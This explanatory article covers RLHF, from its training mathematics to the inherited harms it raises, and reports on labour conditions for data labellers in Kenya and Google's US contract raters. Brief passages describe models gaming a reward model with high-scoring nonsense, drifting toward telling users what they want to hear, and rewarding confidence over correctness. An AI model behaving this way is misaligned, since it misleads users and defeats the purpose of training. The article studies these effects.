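# Risks that preference-based training inherits from earlier machine learning

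## How preference-based training works and how to tell an old harm from a new one

Preference-based training methods adjust an AI model toward outputs that people, or other models, judge to be better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers popularised the method in 2017 with agents that played Atari video games and applied it to language models from 2019. OpenAI made it famous with ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Google and Meta trained their own chatbots with it.

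Preference-based training quickly drew criticism, and much of it sounded familiar. Earlier machine learning had also had problems with badly paid annotators, private data in training sets, prejudiced outputs and secretive developers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey by 32 researchers, asks whether RLHF stands for "Rehashing Lessons from Historical Failures." Answering that question requires knowing how the training works, because a harm can enter at any step.

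### The training, step by step

Preference-based training starts with a language model that developers have trained on web text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. This base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

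Developers partly achieve this with instruction tuning, which is more next-token training on examples of questions with good answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard. The preference steps come after instruction tuning.

The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt from the instruction-tuned model. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. A rater (an annotator who judges outputs) picks the best one. The prompt, the answers and the rater's choice make up one item of preference data. Comparisons are useful because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. However, the chosen answer may be wrong, since the rater picks one even when every answer is wrong.

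Next the developer fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new output layer, so that it produces a single number for any prompt and answer. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

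$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap counts: add 100 to every score and no prediction changes. Training then makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

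$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that answer 1 behind, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is larger. Raters who disagree with each other enter this calculation only as noise.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy and written $\pi$. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

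$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it, and is zero when the two agree. The developer sets $\beta$, which controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense that the reward model scores highly, an extreme case of reward over-optimisation.

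This objective has an exact solution, and the solution bears on almost every argument about inherited harm:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model, reweighted. Whatever web text put into the starting model remains available, at higher or lower odds. And when $\beta$ is small, the reweighting turns mild preferences into overwhelming ones. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, and suppose raters split 73 to 27 between them, a score gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy favours the popular answer by the same 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. Real training need not reach the optimum, but the direction fits what people have observed: Casper and colleagues list a loss of variety in outputs,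 or "mode collapse", among the known effects of the reinforcement learning step.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, runs the same algebra backwards. Solve the equation above for the reward and one gets $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only gaps, that term cancels, which leaves the loss

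$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer can now train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or fresh sampling. This training still ties the policy to the starting model.

Many developers now get some or all of their comparisons from another model, a practice called AI feedback. Lambert writes that by 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

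### The older systems

Three kinds of system that predate RLHF on language models make useful comparisons, and two of them survive inside the pipeline.

A reward model closely resembles an older system, the classifier trained on crowd-labelled data. To build such a classifier, a company pays annotators to tag thousands of items, such as comments that are toxic or harmless, and trains a model to predict the tags for new items. Harm can come from the annotators' working conditions and from their prejudices, which the model reproduces. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers usually train a reward model as a classifier too, one that distinguishes a chosen answer from a rejected one. Developers use a toxicity classifier's scores to filter text that someone else wrote, but they use a reward model's scores to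 train the system that writes the text.

Language models trained on web text alone are also still in use, since every RLHF model starts as one. No rater is involved at that stage, so the harms come from the text: stereotypes, private details, and passages the model has memorised, meaning stored well enough that someone can extract or detect them.

Recommender systems are not part of the pipeline but have a similar purpose. A recommender predicts what a user will click on or watch, ranks items accordingly and retrains on the clicks that follow. Users are not paid for this signal, and many do not know they are giving it. A click is also poor evidence that the item benefited the user. Lambert and colleagues point out that recommenders long ago raised the question of whether a system should follow people's stated preferences or the ones their behaviour implies. Chatbot use also produces implicit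 signals, such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they ask the same thing twice. However, a policy can generate new items that score well, while a recommender can only choose among existing ones.

### How much is inheritance?

Early opinion was hopeful. Liu (2023), in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, granted that concerns about RLHF "echo those of existing AI technologies" but expected it to ease some of them. A diverse pool of raters could counteract old biases, and smaller models that need less data could reduce privacy risks. This forecast relied heavily on the first results from InstructGPT. The privacy prediction looks weak from the design of the pipeline alone, because preference training is added to training on web text and does not replace it.

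Casper and colleagues were less hopeful and more systematic. They sort RLHF's problems three ways.

Some problems are "rather unique to RLHF", in the survey's words, and its example is the joint training of the reward model and policy. The reward model shapes the policy, which then generates the text that raters compare in the next round. If the reward model overrates some feature, such as a certain style of opening, that style becomes more common in the samples, and styles the reward model underrates disappear. Eventually raters have no varied alternatives left with which to correct the error. The effect is not entirely unique to RLHF, because recommender systems also reshape the data they learn from, and one of the two works the survey cites for the effect concerns them.

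A larger group of harms occurs in machine learning generally, even when no human raters are involved. Policies fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, adversaries find inputs that break them, and a model first trained on web text inherits that text's biases.

The remaining problems are fundamental to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The central one is whose values a system should follow. In three studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. A single reward model fitted to such data follows the majority's preferences and treats differing ones as error. Developers using any other method would also have to decide how to handle people who want different things.

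The survey also separates problems that better RLHF could fix from problems that need something other than RLHF. This is a different distinction from the one between old and new problems, since an old problem can be tractable and a problem can be peculiar to RLHF without being serious. The survey classes both problems of joint training as fixable, along with the bias that comes from web text, for which it suggests a better base model.

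The sorting is a thin answer to the question in its title. It takes up part of one paragraph and proceeds by example, so several of the survey's own topics, including most of the difficulties with raters, are not explicitly classified. It also has no category for problems that existed before and then got worse, although the survey describes at least one. Pretrained models already show some tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and RLHF can amplify it, but according to the survey, it is unclear how much RLHF causes it.

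Lambert, Gilbert and Zick look for inherited risks in the mathematics instead. Reinforcement learning took much of its machinery from control theory, the engineering of systems that keep a quantity at a desired level. Lambert's textbook uses the example of a thermostat: the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the temperature, so a given temperature earns the same reward on any day, and there is a best policy to find. According to Lambert and colleagues, "vestigial assumptions" from such control problems survive in RLHF, where they no longer hold.

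Preference-based training takes its measurements from human raters rather than from instruments such as thermometers. Someone who judges hundreds of answers in a row may judge the last ones by a different standard from the first, yet the training treats each judgment as independent. Screen layout also affects what people choose. A comparison of two answers about health care counts the same as a comparison of two answers about food. People's preferences change over their lives, but the reward model assigns one fixed number to each text. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows a single number to stand for a person's preferences, but only if those preferences are consistent in ways that real ones often are not. The problem is worse for groups, because Arrow's impossibility theorem and related results show that no way of combining many people's rankings meets every reasonable standard of fairness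 at once.

The paper separates assumptions, which researchers in some field have stated and defended, from presumptions, which practitioners take for granted. One presumption is that a reward function remains a sound target even when preferences shift. Another is that the only preferences in the finished model are those in the preference data, which is easy to doubt because the reward model starts as a language model trained on web text.

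An example from Casper and colleagues shows how training on comparisons instead of a measured reward can favor the action with the lower average value. Raters always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice what is good about it, and at 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.4 higher, and the policy moves toward A. But B's average value is 4, so training on measured values would have favored B.

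The historical argument has limited weight because it concerns ideas, has no experiment behind it, and false assumptions are often harmless. Lambert's 2026 textbook repeats most of the argument and also calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. These positions are consistent, because mathematics suited to a thermostat works well enough when raters mostly agree about things they can judge. Problems are likely where raters differ for good reasons, or where people approve of something that does not benefit them.

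### Three questions to ask of any harm

None of these accounts gives a procedure for deciding whether the harm in a particular case, such as a labelling contract, a privacy complaint or a biased score, is old or new. Three questions help a good deal. Did the harm occur in systems without a preference step? Does the preference step change how the harm happens, how large it is or who suffers it? Would removing the step remove the harm?

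A harm is inherited if earlier systems caused the same damage by the same mechanism and preference-based training only continues it. A harm is altered if it has an earlier counterpart but the preference step changes how it comes about, how large it is or whom it affects. Removing the step would return an altered harm to its older form without ending it. A harm is new if it depends on optimising a model against learned human approval and has no close earlier counterpart, so removing the step should end it.

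When a model picks up a stereotype from web text, the stereotype already appears in the base model. The penalty in the objective keeps the policy near the starting model, which tends to preserve the stereotype. If nothing else affects it, the harm is inherited. But if raters slightly prefer answers that contain the stereotype, a small $\beta$ can turn that preference into a near-certainty in the output, and the harm is then altered. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the same model before and after the preference step.

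Whether a harm is old or new matters mostly because it affects which remedies are likely to work. People have spent years developing remedies for problems such as biased training data and abusive labelling contracts, and these have a fair chance of still working when the harm is inherited. If the mechanism has changed, an old remedy may act on a part of the system that no longer causes the harm.

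The removal question, whether a harm would stop if a suspected cause were removed, is less useful when a harm has several causes. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which confident language and correct answers go together in the base model, so the reward model learns that confidence is good and training reinforces it. Removing the preference step stops the reinforcement, but breaking the link between confidence and correctness in the base model may stop it too. Both therefore count as causes, but the answers don't show how much each contributed. The removal question can also miss causes entirely, because if web text and raters each carry a prejudice strong enough to produce the harm alone, removing either one changes little.

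Comparing a model before and after a training step can also show that a harm arose in that step without showing why. Casper and colleagues report studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, but add that the exact cause remains unclear. OpenAI had selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. About half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. OpenAI also chose what instructions to give them, and no public research had examined the effects of that choice. Any of these factors could be responsible. Outsiders can rarely make the comparison themselves, because the developers of leading models do not publish full details of their training, which Lambert says now involves many rounds.

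The answer to the third question can depend on what "removing" means. A company that replaces RLHF with DPO keeps the preferences but removes the reward model, which Lambert and colleagues observe is a distinct object that someone could have audited. Switching to AI feedback removes most of the raters but keeps the optimisation. A company that goes back to instruction tuning alone still needs a person or a model to write the examples.

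Taken literally, the question of whether a harm would disappear without the preference step can also attribute too many harms to that step. Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible. Without RLHF, there might have been no mass-market chatbot, and therefore nearly none of the harms such chatbots do, including those that come from web text alone. The question is informative only if we hold the product and its number of users fixed and ask what the preference step adds.

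## Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI

The best-known labour complaint about ChatGPT concerns some three dozen people in Kenya who labelled text for an OpenAI toxicity filter in late 2021 and early 2022, reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. Perrigo (2023) told their story in TIME, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, seven weeks after the chatbot's release. The workers did no RLHF, but critics have held the story against RLHF ever since, and Casper and colleagues cite it in their survey. Toxicity filters are older than preference-based training on language models and can run without it.

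### The work, the pay and the dispute over both

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was trained on web text and was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. OpenAI built a classifier to detect hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, as Facebook and other social media companies had done. To get labelled examples for the classifier, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" company.

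Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Most of the workers were junior labellers, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings a month (about $170), plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. After tax, they took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Only the senior staff who checked the labels could take home as much as $2. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

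Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top. It added that the $12.50 hourly rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats the difference between that rate and the wages as Sama's profit, but a weaker defence of the wages themselves. At that rate, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Paying another $1.40 for each hour would have roughly doubled a junior labeller's pay and cost about $22,000 before tax.

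Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One man told Perrigo that a scene from one of the passages kept coming back to him, and called it "torture". The workers were entitled to counselling, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to produce. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and another said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health.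 It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out without penalty.

The four interviews show that some workers were harmed, but not how many of the three dozen were. The pay figures are more reliable because they come from contracts and payslips.

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and delivered 1,400 of them. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early, giving the illegal content as its reason. Workers said their managors had instead attributed the cancellation to Perrigo's exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, which had just been published. Most of the labellers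 moved to other work without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when Sama explained that it did not want to expose them to such content again, they replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

### What the labels trained

OpenAI confirmed that the Sama workers contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to the removal of toxic text from training data. In the pipeline described in the first section, such a filter can clean the web text before the base model is trained or check the finished chatbot's answers before users see them. The preference step comes between these two points. Sama's workers also did a different task from preference labelling, because they sorted single passages into categories instead of comparing answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a separate group of about 40 contractors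 through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to write and rank answers.

The Kenyan workers' labelling is easy to mistake for RLHF. Perrigo credited them in his headline with making ChatGPT less toxic, and RLHF was the best-known method for improving chatbots' behaviour. TIME later profiled Richard Mathenge, one of the Sama workers, and described the group as classifying toxic material "to train ChatGPT to avoid parroting it", which could also describe RLHF.

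Still, critics of RLHF have a legitimate reason to cite the case. Preference-based training needs large amounts of human judgement, and developers often buy it from the same industry. Some of that judgement must concern distressing material. If a developer wants human raters to teach a chatbot to respond well to a user who is thinking of suicide, someone has to read such conversations and compare the replies.

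There is some evidence that this happens. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, by Rojas for the news agency AFP, describes lawsuits in the United States in which workers accused Scale AI of exposing them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards. Some said they had to converse with a chatbot about topics such as how to poison a person. These are plaintiffs' allegations, but the work they describe is much closer to preference work than anything Perrigo found at Sama. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases, but said it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental health support.

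The Sama case is good evidence of how OpenAI bought dangerous labelling work while it was also developing RLHF, but it contains no information about what preference raters earned, how fast they worked or what they read.

### Older crowd work

Data labelling was poorly paid well before chatbots. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the deep learning boom of the 2010s, got its labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can post small tasks at a fixed price. Workers saw the definition of an object and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that showed it.

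In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks on the site. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying clients posted far more of the work. The result depends on how one counts unpaid time, such as hours spent searching for tasks or doing work that a client rejects.

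The $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk isn't directly comparable to Sama's $2. Mechanical Turk workers are freelancers on piece rates, and many live in the United States, where $2 an hour is a small fraction of the legal minimum. Sama's labellers had monthly salaries and earned a little less than the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist. Sorting pictures of dogs and teapots is also tedious rather than traumatic, as labelling harmful text can be.

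The trauma has a precedent in social media moderation. Before and during the OpenAI project, Sama employed moderators for Facebook who watched executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Perrigo's earlier investigation. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of moderators that report high stress, symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, and secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Moderators who worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Spain, Kenya and Ghana have taken legal action over psychological harm. Sama's Facebook work had no connection to preference-based training, but it involved similar content and nearly the same wage as its OpenAI work.

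### Conditions in Kenya since then

In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and language work, and about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs as a result. Fairwork (2023), a research project that scores companies on their labour practices, then gave Sama 5 out of 10 and found that the company paid a living wage for all hours worked. This assessment came after the OpenAI project, so it doesn't contradict the payslips from 2021 and 2022.

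Other companies kept buying this kind of work in Kenya. In December 2025, Wilson and colleagues sent a ten-question survey to data workers there through a messaging channel organised by a local workers' collective. They received 134 usable responses and paid no one to take part. Of the respondents, 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content, 52 cleaned data and 33 verified user preferences, for example in chatbots.

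The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month before tax, and 104 of the 134 earned less than $300. Only one respondent earned more than $500, and the researchers give the national average as $540. Nearly half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. At the most common pay and hours, a worker would earn about $0.77 to $1.73 an hour, which is not clearly more than Sama paid four years earlier.

Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day, and another 25 saw it every other day. Those who saw more of it did not earn more, even when the researchers compared people with similar hours and experience. Sama's labellers, who received a $70 bonus, may have been better compensated for this exposure than many later workers.

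The survey may overrepresent people with worse jobs or more grievances than average, because its respondents came from a workers' collective's channel. The researchers restrict their conclusions about labour to Kenya. Fifty-one respondents said they had worked directly for OpenAI, which is surprisingly many for a company known to hire Kenyan labellers through contractors. The question excluded work through intermediaries, but some people probably counted it anyway. Respondents could tick several kinds of work, and the paper doesn't give separate pay or exposure figures for the 33 who verified preferences, so it doesn't show whether preference work is better or worse than the rest.

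Rojas's interviews, published by AFP in October 2025, are consistent with the survey. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members, described days spent outlining the wounds of dead people in crime scene photographs, without mental health support. He also complained of very long hours, damaged eyesight and unpaid wages. Kenya has no law on data annotation. The association wants employment contracts, breaks, fair pay and psychological support for people who handle harmful content. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Some labelling elsewhere pays far better, and experts who train chatbots through one Scale AI subsidiary can earn $30 to $50 an hour.

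### What the developers now require

Wellbeing rules to protect suppliers' workers also date from the social media era. Google's *Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation*, for instance, set minimum expectations for suppliers whose staff review graphic, violent or sexual material. AI developers have since extended similar rules to people who give feedback on models.

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), which the company updated in October, lists "reinforcement learning feedback" alongside labelling and content moderation. Suppliers must tell recruits about psychologically unsafe tasks and let workers decline them without retaliation. They must also assess the psychological risks and provide breaks, confidential support, and task rotation or exposure limits where needed. They may not demand an excessive pace. These clauses address most of the four Sama workers' complaints,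 except those about pay. OpenAI requires suppliers to obey local wage laws, which does little for a labeller in a country where the minimum wage is low or none clearly applies.

Anthropic went further on pay when it told AFP that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers. Public documents don't make clear how this works. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) requires crowd-work vendors to meet the minimum expectations in its wellbeing standards, but leaves pay to the contractor and states that the rates Anthropic pays "are not wage rates". The $16 rule must therefore be set out in another document, perhaps the wellbeing standards or contracts with particular vendors. The agreement also makes the contractor cover Anthropic's costs if a worker claims to be its employee.

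It is unclear how much of this reaches the workers. *Locating Risk (2025)*, a study of the people who design distressing AI safety tasks, found that the warnings they give to crowd workers remain ad hoc.

### Could the strain change the model?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the harm to workers might also affect the model. They suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, and that a reward model would then learn the effects of the stress as if they reflected the quality of the answers.

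They suggest that a worker might carry strain from safety labelling into preference ranking, or that the ranking itself might cause strain when the prompts concern abuse, violence or self-harm. The Kenyan survey makes the first possibility somewhat more believable. Its 134 respondents made 272 selections among the four main kinds of work, about two each, so many people do move between tasks. The survey doesn't show how many move from moderation to preference ranking.

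The arithmetic is simple. Suppose unstrained raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a more measured one. Now let strained raters make 20% of the comparisons, and let the strain make them 15 percentage points likelier to choose the comforting answer. Overall, that answer wins $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.53$ of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this exactly gives it a lead of

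$$\Delta r = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12.$$

The lead multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, according to the formula for the ideal policy in the first section. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 1.13, which few users would notice. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 3.3, so an even split between two answers becomes 77 to 23.

Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but does not remove a shift in one direction. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also shift in the same direction as each other. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, but not larger.

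These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The direction of the effect is also a hypothesis. They expect strained raters to reward immediate, unconditional emotional validation, but exhausted raters might just as easily pick the shorter answer.

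The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for such validation grows with the amount of disturbing content the rater has seen. Only a company with records of individual raters could check that. Outsiders can test whether chatbots become especially validating when a user is in distress and stay neutral otherwise. However, a developer might have deliberately trained for that behavior, so a positive result would be weak evidence about the raters.

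### The verdict

The harm in the Sama case is inherited from earlier practice. Before companies had chatbots to train, they paid Mechanical Turk workers badly and exposed moderators to traumatic material. The Sama labellers suffered both, through much the same kind of outsourced work. Removing the preference step would not have spared them, because their labels went into a filter. A ChatGPT with only instruction tuning would still have needed that filter, and probably more than the real one did.

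The same conclusion probably applies to preference raters, but it is less certain. They work in the same industry, sometimes alongside moderators or as moderators themselves, but most of the evidence about what they read and how it affects them comes from lawsuits and inference from related jobs. If strain shifts their rankings, training would alter that part of the harm by amplifying the effects of a rater's distress and passing them on to users.

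The older remedies of exposure limits, counselling and a right to refuse should still work, because they help anyone who reads disturbing text, whatever the labels are for. However, they have failed in practice before. OpenAI believed in 2021 that Sama was already providing all three, but the workers Perrigo interviewed gave a different account.

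## Google's contracted raters and the market for expert trainers

At the start of 2025, about 1,800 people in the United States were judging chatbot answers for Google, work that Sama's labellers had not done for OpenAI. The Google raters assessed Gemini, the company's chatbot, and AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that appear above search results. They were employed by GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, or by staffing agencies that supplied GlobalLogic with additional workers.

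Ricardo Levario left a career in elementary schools and became one of the first 25 "super raters" in May 2023. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how he graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Super raters usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate. Generalist raters do the same kind of work for less money. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, worked on teaching Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, including child sexual abuse. She refused to sign a waiver acknowledging that such work can damage mental health. GlobalLogic did not pursue the matter, and the work stayed the same. These accounts don't distinguish the grading that trained Gemini from the grading that only tested it, but most of the work is much closer to RLHF than the Kenyan toxicity labeling was.

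The Alphabet Workers Union, an affiliate of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), organises Google's contract staff. In its *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, raters reported average wages of $17.47 an hour for generalists and $21.85 for super raters. Goreja (2025), in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, cites WIRED's figures of $28 to $32 for super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic and $18 to $22 for those hired through subcontractors. The higher range probably describes early hires, since some people who joined in 2023 started at those rates, according to the raters' letter.

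These wages are many times what Sama paid in Kenya. Most of the raters' complaints concerned other terms of employment. In their survey, 82% had no paid time off, 85% had no sick leave, and 70% had received no raise when they were promoted. The union published these percentages without saying how many people answered.

### The dismissals of 2025

On January 21, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, the company banned the use of social channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films and pets, but said money and days off were not "really work-appropriate to share with everyone". Levario complained to Hitachi the next day. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 a.m. on Monday, and by 1 p.m. the company had dismissed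 Levario.

The union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise. Eidelson (2025) explains in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that US law protects employees who discuss their pay, whether or not they have a union. GlobalLogic later fired a second organiser, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private union chat.

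GlobalLogic also laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of 2025, and in August more than 200 contract raters lost their jobs without warning. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, got his email on August 15. When he asked for a reason, he was told it was a "ramp-down on the project". Workers alleged that the cuts were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions, and that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer in May and had not commented on the August cuts when Goreja's article appeared.

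The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for Levario than for the August group. In Levario's case there is a recording, a new policy and a series of events that took place within weeks. The August dismissals could have happened because a client ended a project. It would help to know whether union members were more common among the people who lost their jobs than among those who stayed, but none of these accounts makes that comparison.

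In spring 2025 the labour board had too few members to issue rulings. It was issuing them again by April 2026, when it held that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, at Accenture. Google planned to appeal (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*).

### Rating search results

Google paid people to judge search results long before it had a chatbot. Kirn Gill II, who does this work through the contractor Telus, describes it in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows Gill the results side by side. Gill ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages.

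An RLHF rater does nearly the same thing with two answers, but the judgement is used differently. Gill's rankings help Google compare versions of a system that finds other people's pages, while a preference rating can help train a reward model and so change what the policy writes.

Chatbot answers are also harder to check than web pages, because each answer is new text that has no author or reputation to judge it by and may contain a new mistake. Lauzon said that when raters did not know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini consistently gets a fact wrong, a rater who follows this advice will tend to approve the error, and a reward model trained on the ratings will learn to score it highly. In late 2024 Google also stopped telling raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and asked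 them to rate the parts they understood instead.

The labour complaints began before GlobalLogic's contract. Some of Google's search raters earned as little as $10 an hour until 2023, when a union campaign won them a raise to about $14. That year contractors were also reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at great speed and for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In June the union filed charges on behalf of six Search and Bard raters who had lost their jobs after speaking publicly about conditions, as it announced in *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). Many of the GlobalLogic raters' complaints two years later were similar to those of these earlier workers, who judged both search results and chatbot answers.

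### The union's survey

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers far more than Google. The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated chatbots, and others rated search results, moderated content or wrote text. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it through workers' networks. They also interviewed 15 respondents who had volunteered, each for about an hour over Zoom.

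A union recruiting these workers has a reason to publicise bad conditions, and people with grievances are more likely to fill in such a questionnaire. The percentages therefore describe only the 160 respondents, not all American raters. Some of the percentages are also inconsistent, with independent contractors making up 23% of the sample in one passage and 19% in another.

The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. The researchers estimate annual pay at $22,620 by assuming 52 paid weeks. That assumption is generous, since these workers often have no holiday pay and their median time with their employer was one year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through the job.

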